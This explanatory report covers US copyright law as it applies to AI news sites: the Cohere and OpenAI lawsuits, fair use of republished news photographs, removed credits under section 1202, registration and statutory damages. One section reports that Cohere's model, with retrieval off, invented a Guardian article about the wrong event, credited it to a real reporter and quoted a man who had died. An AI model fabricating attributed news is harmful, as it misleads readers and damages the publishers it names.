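McMahon accepted that Cohere may republish facts. But the publishers had given her 75 examples, describing 50 as verbatim copies and 25 as a mixture of copying and close paraphrase. One answer, about undecided voters, reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs in a New Yorker article with very minor changes. *Cohere loses its partial motion to dismiss* (2025), a post on the copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, includes long extracts in which McMahon held that copying whole paragraphs contradicted Cohere's claim to have used only the facts. She also cited the publishers' allegation that the summaries were "parroting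 the piece's organization, writing style, and punctuation".

Cohere had cited *Comline*, the 1999 ruling on Japanese business news, to argue that a copier can generally take a fifth of an article. McMahon replied that the judges in that case had expressly refused to set such a rule.

The ruling helps newsrooms less than it might seem to. McMahon rejected an argument about summaries by using an answer that repeated eight paragraphs out of ten, which is hardly a summary. She did not rule that the Oregonian summary would infringe on its own. *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), from the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, called Cohere's argument "almost frivolous" in light of the examples, but suggested that the company might have meant only the outputs that did not repeat the articles.

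Nor did she find that Cohere had infringed anything. She had to accept the publishers' facts at this stage, so she decided only that a jury could find infringement if the outputs were as they described. Several things remain open:

- Whether the 25 mixed examples are substantially similar to the articles. The publishers themselves told McMahon that this needed a full record, including testimony.
- Whether the summaries are fair use. No court had yet decided that question for any AI summary tool when Diab (2026), in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*, reviewed the cases in February.
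- Whether ordinary customers ever receive such answers. The examples came from the publishers' investigators, one of whom asked for "the full unaltered article". Cohere says that no genuine user would behave like this. McMahon held that the objection could not defeat the claims at this stage, but the blog expects it to matter a great deal later.

The decision doesn't bind judges in Illinois. The Record could still use the publishers' method of colour-marked comparisons, because they let a judge see at once what a rewrite has kept from the original.

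### Other rulings on AI summaries

Seven months before McMahon's ruling, Judge Sidney Stein of the same court dismissed a claim over news summaries. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes the magazine Mother Jones, had sued OpenAI and Microsoft over bullet-point lists and short paragraphs that it called abridgements of its articles. Stein found that the summaries differed from the articles in "style, tone, length, and sentence structure". Cohere later used the same words about its own summaries.

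The publishers suing Cohere said that the earlier complaint had shown no verbatim copying or close paraphrase. Diab read the summaries in that complaint and found lengthy verbatim extracts in two of them, which makes the two rulings harder to reconcile. Format may explain part of the difference. A list of key points breaks up an article's sentences and often reorders them, while a summary in continuous prose can easily follow them in order. AI news sites generally publish continuous prose, so their format is closer to that of Cohere's summaries.

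In October 2025 Stein allowed novelists to pursue a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of the "Game of Thrones" books, because the summaries used the author's setting, plot and characters. The ruling doesn't help newspapers much, because reporters don't invent the events they describe.

Google won an antitrust case over AI news summaries in September 2026. Penske Media, which owns Variety and Rolling Stone, had objected that Google required publishers to accept AI summaries of their articles to appear in its search results. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the suit, reasoning that a publisher's expectation of search traffic is not an agreement, according to TheWrap's *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles*. Penske may file again. Because the ruling concerned antitrust law, it gives Surround Sound no defence to a copyright claim.

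### Articles the publishers never wrote

With retrieval switched off, Command sometimes invented an article when asked for a real one. An investigator requested a Guardian story about survivors of the 2023 attack on the Nova music festival in Israel. The model produced one about a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia, credited it to a Guardian reporter, and quoted a man who, according to Advance Local Media, had died in the shooting.

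The publishers sued for trademark infringement, arguing that readers would think articles invented by Cohere's AI and falsely attributed to the publishers were really theirs. McMahon found this plausible, especially because the publishers license their work to other AI companies, as Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* explains. Mondaq's *Cited and Indicted* suggests that her decision may be the first to hold that such false attribution can violate trademark law.

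The Record alleges nearly the opposite, that another outlet republished The Record's real work. Trademark law would probably be of little use against that. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company had adapted someone else's video series and sold it under its own name, and the Supreme Court refused to let a trademark claim substitute for a copyright claim.

### The Cohere case in 2026

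The two sides have spent much of 2026 exchanging evidence. In June a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their newsroom policies on AI use, according to *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* (Weld, 2026). Surround Sound might well ask The Record for similar policies.

Requests for summary judgment are due on December 18, 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026). The court is therefore unlikely to rule before 2027 on whether the summaries infringe copyright or are fair use.

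In the 2025 decision, McMahon allowed the publishers to argue that Cohere was liable for its users' infringement if the company had reason to know of it. The Supreme Court has since limited this kind of liability for internet service providers, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026). That may have weakened this part of the decision, but it shouldn't affect the claims over what Cohere itself copied.

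### The OpenAI litigation and the question of training

Stein is also handling the combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which both sides asked him in September 2026 to rule without a trial. The news publishers argue that chatbot answers written from retrieved articles are not fair use because they serve the same purpose as the articles, delivering news, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI replies that its expert found only 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). But that count leaves out close paraphrases, and most of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with news. The publishers have striking evidence of harm to the market, the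 fourth fair use factor. The head of ChatGPT wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period", and Microsoft found that click-through rates to the New York Times and Daily News sites were 83–93% lower from its chatbot than from its ordinary search engine, according to Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6 but had not taken up the fair use question five days later, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

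Much of that litigation is about training, which raises a different question from publishing a rewrite. To train a model, a developer copies huge numbers of documents, which readers don't see, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. The developer can argue that it used an article to teach the model patterns of language, not to tell anyone the news. A site that publishes a rewritten article can't make that argument about the published version.

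Judges have not settled whether training AI models on copyrighted work is fair use. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that the AI company Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that its use of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, and another judge approved the deal in July 2026, according to Reason's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026). A federal appeals court has since ruled against ROSS, a defunct legal research start-up, over its use of material from the Westlaw database. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

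The US government supports OpenAI's position on training, but in its brief it asks courts to judge training separately from what a model shows the public, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*.

Even if a model had been trained on every story The Record ever published, an article that North Shore Weekly used it to write from a village's minutes might copy nothing from The Record. A model trained on none of those stories could still produce an infringing paraphrase if someone gave it one to reword. Surround Sound, with its 12 employees, probably rents a model that another company trained, so any claim over training would be mainly against that company.

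Copies made during retrieval fall somewhere in between. Like training copies, they are usually hidden from readers, but the software makes them to write about a particular article. The US Copyright Office, in a report that Diab quotes, considers retrieval "less likely to be transformative" when its purpose is to summarise works such as news articles. US courts have held, however, that internal copying may be fair use if the public never receives a substantial part of the protected expression, as with Google's scans of library books, which let people search the text.

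An AI site could rely on the Google ruling if it stored a newspaper's article but published only the facts it extracted. Its case would be harder than Google's, because a book search tool doesn't compete with books the way local news stories compete with each other.

### A chatbot's answer and a published article

Cohere's software answers requests, while North Shore Weekly publishes finished articles under its own name. AI companies emphasize this difference. The AI search company Perplexity says it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* (Varona, 2026). The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune reply that Perplexity can't blame users for the outputs of a system it built, according to *NYT, Tribune Say Perplexity Can't Fault Users For Bot Outputs* (Moreno, 2026).

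Surround Sound could not easily blame its readers for any infringement, because no reader asks North Shore Weekly to write a particular story and the company says its own journalists choose the sources.

The Record's evidence should also be easier to collect. Cohere's answers appear in private conversations, so the publishers needed investigators to ask it questions, and they now face an argument about whether real customers ask such questions. North Shore Weekly's articles are on a public website, so the Record can save the pages and doesn't have to show how a typical reader would have phrased a prompt.

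Cohere may have a better fair use argument too. Diab thinks courts should look at what AI search tools do as a whole, since people can use them to compare sources and ask further questions, which a finished news article doesn't let them do.

But The Record may have less copied text to show a judge. Some of the most damaging outputs in the Cohere case came from investigators' requests for complete articles. A company that publishes under its own name has good reason to tell its model to use new wording, so North Shore Weekly's stories may look more like the Oregonian summary than the New Yorker one. If so, an Illinois judge would have to decide how closely a company may paraphrase a news story, without near-verbatim copies as evidence.

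## Republished news photographs: rulings of 2014, 2022 and 2024

A republished photograph, unlike a rewritten story, usually leaves a judge with no facts to set aside. A rival can take another picture from the same spot, but anyone who copies the file takes all the photographer's choices of angle, framing, light and moment. The Record accuses North Shore Weekly of copying its photographs, according to Kennedy.

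An identical file also leaves little doubt about copying, and copiers sometimes leave other evidence. Flynn (2026), in *SokolskyFilm, Fair Use, and Why Context Might Soon Be Everything In Copyright*, mentions a blogger who copied a picture by the fashion photographer Melvin Sokolsky and saved it as "melvin-sokolsky5.jpg".

Disputes over republished photographs tend to depend on fair use. Photographers won two recent appeals against news sites. The Seventh Circuit ruled against a photographer in 2014, but in that case the copier had altered the picture almost beyond recognition.

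### A temporary lake in Death Valley

In March 2019 a storm dropped about a third of Death Valley's annual rain in one day and left a shallow lake ten miles long. Elliot McGucken hiked for hours to reach it and photographed the mountains reflected in the water. SF Gate, the Daily Mail, Smithsonian Magazine and several other outlets ran his pictures with his permission.

Pub Ocean, a British company that runs a network of websites, used 12 of the photographs in an article about the lake without asking. The article earned $6,815.66 from advertising in a year. McGucken sued, and the trial judge ruled that this was fair use. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *McGucken v. Pub Ocean Limited* (2022), in an opinion by Judge Nguyen.

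Pub Ocean used the pictures as McGucken had intended, to show the lake. The company argued that it had placed them in a "wider context", since the article also touched on deserts, wildflowers and a vanishing island. Nguyen replied that, by this reasoning, putting any song in a playlist would make it fair use. Calling the article news reporting did little to help Pub Ocean either. Nguyen accepted that a news outlet has a better argument when the picture is itself the story, as it might be if people disputed whether a photograph was genuine.

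Pub Ocean also pointed out that 28 of the article's 40 pictures came from other sources. But under the statute, courts compare the amount copied with the original work, not with the copier's article, and Pub Ocean had copied nearly all of each photograph.

McGucken had little direct evidence of lost income, and he licensed the pictures again about a month after the article appeared. Nguyen gave this little weight because she thought his licensing market would collapse if other sites also used the pictures without permission. Pub Ocean had used them in the same way as the sites that got permission. Nguyen found that all four fair use factors favoured McGucken. The article had credited him and linked to his Instagram page, according to the U.S. Copyright Office (2021), but the credit played no part in her reasoning.

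### A concert photograph without its credit

Larry Philpot photographed the musician Ted Nugent on stage in 2013 and put the picture on Wikimedia Commons, a library of free images. Anyone could use the photo without paying if they credited Philpot and his website.

Three years later Independent Journal Review (IJR), a news site, ran a list called "15 Signs Your Daddy Was a Conservative". One sign was a fondness for Nugent, which IJR illustrated with Philpot's picture. IJR did not credit Philpot but linked to Nugent's Wikipedia page, through which a reader could find a credit with some effort. The article earned about $2 to $3 in advertising revenue.

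The trial judge thought the use was fair because the list gave the photograph a new context. The Fourth Circuit disagreed. In *Larry Philpot v. Independent Journal Review*, Judge Wynn (2024) reasoned that Philpot and IJR had both used the picture to depict Nugent, much as both portraits in *Warhol* illustrated stories about Prince. IJR's use was commercial even though it earned very little, since the test was whether the site stood to profit without paying "the customary price", here a credit to the photographer.

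IJR also argued that a photographer who gives a picture away can't lose money when someone copies it. Wynn answered that courts in his circuit presume harm when a commercial user simply duplicates a work. Philpot also had evidence of a market. His standard fee was $3,500, and a television company had paid $4,500 to license some of his pictures. By the same reasoning, a newsroom that lets the local school reuse its photographs for free can still object when a commercial site copies them.

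### A mayor's portrait on a T-shirt

Paul Soglin, the mayor of Madison, Wisconsin, wanted to shut down an annual street party that he had attended as a student. For the 2012 party, the company Sconnie Nation printed shirts with his face and the words "Sorry for Partying". It sold 54. The image of his face came from a portrait by Michael Kienitz, which Soglin had posted on the city's website with Kienitz's permission.

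Sconnie Nation had removed the background, reduced the picture to a few flat tones and turned the mayor lime green. In *Michael Kienitz v. Sconnie Nation, LLC* (2014), Judge Easterbrook wrote for the Seventh Circuit that, "as with the Cheshire Cat, only the smile remains". The shirts kept only a hint of that smile and the outline of Soglin's face, which can't be copyrighted. The company could have got the same effect from a snapshot taken in the street.

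Easterbrook was sceptical of asking whether a use is "transformative" because that could override the owner's right to make derivative works, a risk the Supreme Court later warned of in *Warhol*. He preferred to apply the four factors in the statute, especially the effect on the market. He asked whether the copy substitutes for the original or complements it. A T-shirt is no substitute for a portrait, and Kienitz didn't claim that the shirts had reduced his sales or disrupted a plan to license the picture for clothing.

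Easterbrook still had some sympathy for Kienitz. Sconnie Nation wanted to mock the mayor, not the photograph, so it didn't need this particular picture, and fair use "is not designed to protect lazy appropriators". Kienitz also promised his subjects that he would license their portraits only for dignified uses, and fewer people might hire him if his pictures ended up on shirts like these. But he hadn't made that argument, and so little of his photograph remained on the shirts that Sconnie Nation won.

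### The same picture on a rival's story

Suppose the newspaper in Alder Grove, the invented village with the footbridge, also had a staff photograph of residents collecting donations. An AI site publishes its own version of the story, written only from the facts, and puts that photograph at the top. The site's text is probably lawful, but its use of the photograph very probably infringes copyright.

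The paper and the site would use the picture for the same purpose, to show local readers what happened at the meeting. The site's copy would also be a substitute in Easterbrook's sense, because someone who has seen the picture on one site has less reason to visit the other. The site might argue that nobody else photographed the hat. Nguyen did count it against Pub Ocean that it hadn't shown other pictures to be unavailable, but she also wanted a new purpose that would justify the copying. Scarcity doesn't supply that purpose, and is more likely to be a reason to pay for the picture.

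Market harm could be the paper's weak point. McGucken and Philpot both sold licences, which many small newsrooms rarely do. Wynn's presumption of harm doesn't bind a judge in Illinois, and Kienitz's failure to claim lost sales hurt him in the Seventh Circuit. An Illinois newsroom should therefore bring some evidence, such as reprint fees it has charged or a drop in website visits when a rival runs its pictures.

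Other recent rulings mostly support the newspaper. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Romanova v. Amilus Inc* (2025) describes a subscription website that took a National Geographic picture of a woman with two snakes for an article about pet trends. The Second Circuit rejected fair use in that case too.

Trial judges have sometimes found fair use. In *Korman v. Free Beacon LLC* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, a conservative news site had cut out a campaign photographer's portrait of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and set it beside a picture of her dented Tesla. Judge Brinkema held that this was fair use because the photographer had wanted to flatter the congresswoman and the site wanted to criticise her. An AI site that reports a village meeting neutrally can't claim a similar difference in purpose.

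The Sokolsky case is more worrying for photographers. The blogger ran Sokolsky's entire picture, unaltered, in a post advising army wives on what to wear. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled this fair use, calling the photograph "insubstantial in context" because the surrounding advice did not depend on it. Flynn, a lawyer, criticises the decision for letting the text around a photograph excuse copying all of it. It is also hard to reconcile with *McGucken*, which binds that judge and rejected much the same argument. Even if the decision stands, fashion advice differs much more from a 1962 fashion photograph than two reports of the same council vote differ from each other.

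### Who owns a newspaper's photographs

A newsroom can prove that a rival copied a picture and still lose because the picture belongs to someone else.

If an employee took a photograph as part of the job, the employer owns the copyright unless the two have signed an agreement to the contrary. Timothy Sepi sued Netflix for using clips from eight videos he had filmed in its series *Tiger King*, and the ownership of seven depended on what his job had been. He had filmed those seven while working for an Oklahoma zoo for $150 a week, and the eighth after he left. The trial judge ruled that Sepi didn't own the first seven because he had made them as an employee. In *Whyte Monkee Productions, LLC v. Netflix, Inc* (2026), the Tenth Circuit refused to consider his argument that the zoo had hired him only to film tours, because he hadn't made it at trial. The court treated the eighth video as his but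 found that Netflix had made fair use of it.

The newsroom would therefore normally own a reporter's phone picture of a board meeting, but it might not own one the reporter took at a family picnic, even if the paper later printed it.

Freelancers generally keep the copyright in their pictures. A newspaper that commissions a picture can be its legal author only if both sides sign a document saying so. Without one, an emailed request and a paid invoice usually give the paper permission to publish but no right to sue a rival that republishes the picture, though the freelancer could still sue. A newsroom can also give up rights by contract, for example by selling exclusive rights in its pictures to a photo agency.

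If a village or school supplied the picture as a handout, it may also have sent it to the rival, so an identical file is weak evidence that the rival copied it from the newspaper. A version with the newspaper's own crop or colour correction probably came from the newspaper's site, but that doesn't give the newspaper a copyright in the handout.

### Whether the site had permission

A site with a licence doesn't infringe as long as it keeps to the terms, which IJR failed to do with the Nugent picture.

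A newsroom that posts pictures or videos on social media may have agreed to some reuse when it opened its account. Loeb & Loeb's *Richardson v. Townsquare Media, Inc* (2026) summarises a Second Circuit ruling on XXL, a hip-hop news site that embedded a videographer's interview from YouTube. An embedded video plays on the news site through the platform's own player. The judges held that XXL had a licence, because anyone who uploads a video to YouTube accepts terms that let other users embed it.

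XXL was less successful in defending its use of the same man's video of Michael Jordan breaking up a fight. It had embedded the video from a blog's post on X and put a still from it behind the headline. The trial judge dismissed the claims over the video and the still, but the Second Circuit revived them. XXL couldn't show at that early stage that running the whole video was fair use, and the still was too prominent to count as trivial.

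A newsroom that posts clips on YouTube probably can't stop a rival from embedding them, but it may be able to object if the rival takes stills from them. Other platforms have their own terms. McGucken also sued Newsweek for embedding his Instagram posts, but that case settled.

### Cropped, shrunken and AI-altered copies

Cropping a photograph rarely helps a copier's defense. IJR had trimmed the empty space around Nugent, but Wynn held that it had still taken the "heart" of the picture. Brinkema took the same view of the cut-out of Ocasio-Cortez, although she ruled for the site on other grounds.

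Shrinking a picture can matter if it changes the picture's purpose. Search engines may show thumbnails because a thumbnail points users to the source and is a poor substitute for the full-sized image. SignalNews, the network that ran a low-resolution copy of a Virginia newspaper's photograph, could try this argument because it links to the original story. But it used the picture to illustrate its own summary, and many readers wouldn't notice the lower quality on a phone.

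None of these rulings dealt with photographs altered by AI. A judge would probably ask how much of the photographer's expression survives and whether the new image serves the same purpose as the original. If software only sharpens the picture or changes its colours, the outcome should be the same as for a cropped photograph.

The case is harder if a site has an image model turn the Alder Grove photograph into a watercolour. The site could cite *Kienitz*, but Sconnie Nation kept little more than an outline of the original photograph. The watercolour would keep the poses, the composition and the moment the hat changed hands, and it would illustrate the same news for the same readers. Warhol also heavily altered the photograph behind his portrait of Prince, and his foundation still lost on the purpose of the use. The site would probably lose too, unless the model changed the scene so much that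 an ordinary observer would not recognise the photograph in it.

Courts may change how they compare altered images. Copyhype (2026) reported in June that the Ninth Circuit had agreed to reconsider its five-decade-old "total concept and feel" test of substantial similarity, though the outcome won't bind judges in Illinois.

The site could avoid using the photograph by generating a picture of villagers passing a hat in a meeting room with an AI model. That would copy only an idea, so the newspaper would have no copyright claim unless the result closely resembled its photograph. However, readers would see an invented picture of a real event.

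## Removed credits, copyright registration and damages

When a news site copies another site's work, it often removes photographers' credits and usually removes article bylines. US law treats the removal as a separate violation from the copying, with its own statutory damages. For a small newsroom, these can be worth more than the statutory damages for copying, which are available only to owners who registered their work in time.

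### What section 1202 forbids

Section 1202 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998, protects copyright management information. This includes titles, the names of authors and owners, copyright notices and terms of use, provided they are "conveyed in connection with" a copy of the work. A credit in a photo caption should qualify, but a general notice at the foot of a website is less certain to.

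Nobody may remove such information without permission, or distribute copies knowing that someone else has removed it. The owner has to prove two things about what the defendant knew:

- The defendant removed the information intentionally or, if it only distributed the copy, knew that the information was missing without the owner's permission.
- It also knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement.

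Intent is harder to judge when copying is automated. Software that fetches articles often keeps the main text and discards the rest of the page, including the byline. A company could argue that nobody decided to remove anything, and a newsroom could reply that someone chose and configured the software. The question is simpler if a producer saw a credited photograph and published it without the credit.

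The claim over removed credits requires a link to infringement, which limits its use against rewritten stories. A story that takes only facts does not infringe copyright, so omitting the byline does not conceal any infringement in that story. A newsroom could still base the claim on the copy that the software stored, unless storing it was fair use.

Section 1202 also forbids false copyright information. A publisher that put its own staff byline on another newsroom's article might violate this provision, but only if it knew the byline was false and intended to assist or conceal infringement.

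### Where the $25,000 figure probably comes from

A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation of section 1202. The Record's demand for up to $25,000 per incident very probably rests on that section, because the ordinary maximums for infringement are $30,000 and $150,000 per work. However, Kennedy doesn't mention removed credits.

Other plaintiffs calculate damages the same way. In October 2026, the owners of 274 Elvis Presley songs sued Anthropic over lyrics. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) gives the totals they asked for as $6.85 million for removed copyright information, or $25,000 per song, and $41.1 million for infringement, or $150,000 per song.

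A violation is an act by the defendant, however many people see the result. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a photographer accused AP of distributing her picture without her name and copyright notice. The picture showed smoke from the crash of Flight 93 on September 11, 2001. A federal judge in Pennsylvania held that sending it to many subscribers at once was a single violation. By that reasoning, The Record could not count each North Shore Weekly reader as a separate violation.

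A judge can reduce the award, even to nothing, if the violator proves it had no reason to think it was breaking the law. The judge can also triple the award against anyone who violates the section again within three years of losing a case.

### Raw Story and The Intercept

News publishers have had mixed results suing AI companies under section 1202. Raw Story and AlterNet, two online news outlets, sued OpenAI in February 2024. They alleged that it had stripped authors' names, titles and other details from thousands of their articles before using them to train ChatGPT. They did not sue for copyright infringement.

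Judge McMahon, who later ruled in the Cohere case, dismissed the suit that November. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury, and she found that the outlets had not alleged "any actual adverse effects" from the removal, according to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King. She allowed them to ask to amend their complaint, but later denied the request.

The Intercept, another online outlet, had more success in the same courthouse with a similar complaint. Judge Jed Rakoff let the case go ahead because he considered the removal of copyright information close enough to infringement, a long-recognised injury. He allowed the claim that OpenAI had removed the information, but dismissed the claim that it had distributed copies without it and all claims against Microsoft.

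Judge Stein also let only some of these claims proceed in April 2025. He allowed the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting to pursue OpenAI for removing copyright information, but dismissed the same claim from the New York Times and all the news publishers' claims over distribution. More publishers have sued since. Memphis Magazine (2026) reports that a group that began with some 400 local newspapers had grown to 60 publishers with more than 550 publications by September 16, 2026, and that it also accuses OpenAI of removing credits and notices.

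The Record should find it easier to show the injury that McMahon doubted. OpenAI's alleged removals happened during training, where no reader saw the result. If North Shore Weekly published a Record photograph without its credit, the public saw the picture and could not tell who took it.

### Must the copy be identical?

Some judges apply section 1202 only when the copy is identical or nearly identical to the original. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers alleged that an AI coding assistant reproduced their code without its licence terms. Judge Jon Tigar in California dismissed the claim in 2024 because the programmers had not shown identical copies, then allowed them to appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit.

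The argument for this rule is that removing a byline means taking a work that carries one and producing the same work without it. Someone who writes a new text has not removed a byline, even if the text is similar enough to infringe. Without the rule, nearly every infringement suit could also become a section 1202 suit, since copiers rarely reproduce the owner's notice.

The statute refers to "copies of works" and doesn't contain the word "identical", and copyright law has long treated an inexact reproduction as a copy. In *ADR International v. Institute for Supply Management* (2023), a federal judge in Texas rejected the identical-copy requirement for this reason. Under that requirement, a copier would also be able to avoid a claim over removed credits by changing a few words.

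For an AI news site, this dispute could decide the whole claim over text. An article copied verbatim without its byline satisfies either reading. A close paraphrase, such as the second version of the Alder Grove story, would probably fail under Tigar's approach and might succeed under the Texas one, though neither ruling binds a judge in Illinois. Photographs raise little difficulty because a republished file is normally the same picture, but a crop or an AI alteration could raise the same dispute.

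### Registration before suing

An author has copyright in a story as soon as it is written, but can't sue over a US work without registering it. In *Fourth Estate Public Benefit Corp. v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court unanimously held that applying for registration is not enough. Fourth Estate, a news organisation, had licensed articles to a website that kept displaying them after cancelling the licence. Fourth Estate applied to register the articles but sued before the Copyright Office had acted, which the Court ruled was too soon.

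The wait can last months, although the Office will speed up an application for an extra fee ($800 at the time of the ruling). If the Office refuses to register the work, the owner can still sue. Once the work is registered, the owner can also recover for earlier infringement.

A separate deadline determines what the owner can recover. Section 412 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code rules out statutory damages and attorney's fees for infringement that began after publication but before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of first publication. Suppose a newsroom publishes a story on January 10 and a rival copies it the next day. If the newsroom registers by April 10, it can seek statutory damages and attorney's fees. If it registers on April 20, it can still sue, but only for an injunction, its actual losses and the rival's profits from the copying. If another rival first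 copies the story in May, the newsroom can seek statutory damages and attorney's fees from that rival with either registration date.

Congress included the three-month grace period for registration because, according to a House of Representatives report, people might copy "newsworthy or suddenly popular works" before the owner has had a reasonable chance to register them. Registration takes effect on the day the Copyright Office receives a complete application, so a newsroom doesn't lose its remedies if the Office is slow to examine the application.

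Section 412 restricts only the remedies for infringement. Damages for removed credits come from a different part of the statute, and courts have generally allowed those claims without registration. A newsroom that missed the registration deadline therefore has a good reason to sue over removed credits under section 1202. That might explain The Record's $25,000 figure, but Kennedy doesn't say what The Record had registered or when.

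### Registering a whole news site

A newsroom that publishes several stories a day can hardly file a separate application for each. Since July 2024 it has been able to register a calendar month of updates to its website together for $95, or $1,140 a year. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Group Registration of Updates to a News Website* (2024) sets out the conditions:

- The newsroom uploads a copy of its home page for each day on which it published something new. If the page scrolls endlessly, the first 25 pages are enough.
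- Each update must be a "work made for hire", meaning in practice that employees put the site together as part of their jobs.
- The registration covers individual articles and photographs only if the newsroom fully owns them and published them there first.

Freelancers' pictures and school handouts therefore usually aren't covered by it. The Office doesn't check who owns each item, so the newsroom may have to prove ownership in court. It may also have to prove that an article was on the site that month, since a home page shows little more than headlines. The Office lets applicants list titles and links to archived pages, which would help prove this, and warns newsrooms to keep their own copies.

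Groups representing writers and photographers asked for a three-month window to match the deadline in section 412. The Copyright Office refused, partly because it was adapting an existing application form that accepts only one month. A newsroom that files early each month will still meet the deadline comfortably.

The option was open only to sites with a broad range of news "on all subjects and activities" until August 13, when the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) loosened the definition. A site now only needs to report current events on a variety of subjects and update frequently. The Record would probably have qualified under the old wording too.

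### Registering the wrong thing

A copyright registration may not cover the part of a work that the defendant copied. A music producer posted a hip-hop beat online, heard something similar in a well-known rapper's song, and then registered his sound recording but not the musical composition. In October 2025 the Seventh Circuit ruled against him in *Richardson v. Kharbouch* (summarised by the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, 2025). Copyright in a recording protects only against duplication of the actual recorded sounds, and he had no evidence that the rapper had done more than imitate the music.

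The rule about duplication applies only to sound recordings, so it doesn't make articles harder to protect. But a newsroom can make a similar mistake by registering only the photograph that runs with a story. That registration doesn't cover the text if a rival paraphrases it.

### What fifteen copied items might be worth

Under the U.S. Code (2025), an owner who registered in time can claim either its actual losses plus the infringer's profits or statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work for ordinary infringement. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to think it was infringing. That defence generally fails when the copy the infringer used carried a copyright notice, which gives newsrooms a reason to print one.

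Suppose an AI site copies ten articles and five photographs from a newsroom and removes the byline or credit from each. Assume all 15 copies infringe, each counts as a separate work, and each removal is one violation of section 1202. For the late registrations, assume the newsroom would have charged $100 to reprint an article and $200 for a photograph, and the site made a $10 profit on each item.

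| | Registered in time | Registered late |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement | $11,250 to $450,000, or up to $2,250,000 if wilful | $2,150 |
| Removed credits | $37,500 to $375,000 | $37,500 to $375,000 |
| Total | $48,750 to $825,000, or up to $2,625,000 if wilful | $39,650 to $377,150 |

Late registration greatly reduces what the infringement claim is worth. The $2,150 would barely pay for a day of a lawyer's time, and even $10 per item may be too high, since the list with the Ted Nugent photograph earned its publisher only $2 or $3. The newsroom can make the site account for its revenue and prove any deductions, but that doesn't help much when there is little revenue.

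The removed credits make the late claim viable if the newsroom can prove what the site knew. The totals also assume that a judge would award damages both for copying a photograph and for removing its credit. Courts have often allowed both because they are different wrongs, but a judge who thought the sum excessive could stay near the bottom of each range. Judges often start from a normal licence fee and multiply it, so the top figures are a poor guide to what a local newsroom would receive.

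If the ten articles turn out to be lawful rewrites, infringement damages would come from the five photographs alone. Those damages would be $3,750 to $150,000 if the newsroom had registered the photographs in time (or up to $750,000 for wilful copying), and $1,050 if it had not. The removed photo credits would add $12,500 to $125,000.

Suing a founder alongside the company doesn't double the infringement award if the two are jointly liable. Repeated use of the same work doesn't multiply the award either. A photograph posted on three of a network's sites would still bring one infringement award, though the newsroom could argue that three postings without a credit were three violations of section 1202.

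### When items count as separate works

The calculation depends heavily on treating the 15 items as 15 works. The statute counts all parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages, and a news website is arguably a compilation.

The Seventh Circuit dealt with this problem in *Sullivan v. Flora*. Amy Sullivan, a graphic designer, made 33 illustrations for Flora, a maker of herbal supplements, which then used them in other advertisements without permission. She asked for a separate award for each illustration. Flora replied that the illustrations formed two compilations, which entitled her to at most two awards. The trial judge sided with Sullivan, and a jury awarded her $3.6 million. In 2019 the Seventh Circuit threw out the award because nobody had determined whether each illustration was a work of its own, according to Justia's *Sullivan v. Flora, Inc* (2019).

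The trial judge had looked only at how Sullivan registered the illustrations. The Seventh Circuit told judges to ask instead whether each item has independent economic value, meaning "distinct and discernable value to the copyright holder". When the case went back, the trial judge again approved 33 awards, this time without a trial. The appeals court reversed that decision too, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Sullivan v. Flora, Inc* (2023). An owner therefore needs evidence about the items, not just a long list of them.

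Most news articles should pass this test, because readers find and share them one at a time, and another publisher might pay to reprint one without wanting the rest of that day's site. A newsroom could support this with page views or reprint fees for individual stories. Photographs vary more. A single picture of a fire has obvious value by itself, but a judge might treat 12 similar frames from a parade gallery as one work.

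The Copyright Office takes a stricter view of group registrations. When it created the option for news sites, it said the owner of a website registered as a compilation may seek only one award for the whole compilation, even if the defendant copied every item in it. Publishers' groups urged the Office to adopt the independent value test, but it declined. However, the Office treats each update in the month as a separate collective work. If the 15 items came from six daily updates, its approach would allow six awards, or $4,500 to $180,000 in total.

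A federal judge in Illinois has to follow the Seventh Circuit, which has held that the form of registration does not determine the number of awards. A newsroom there can probably use the cheap monthly registration and still ask for an award per article. Elsewhere, particularly in New York, where the Second Circuit has been more willing to treat a collection as one work, a newsroom might want to register its most valuable stories and pictures individually.

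### Injunctions

For a newsroom with a continuing problem, an order to stop may be worth more than the money. Late registration doesn't prevent one.

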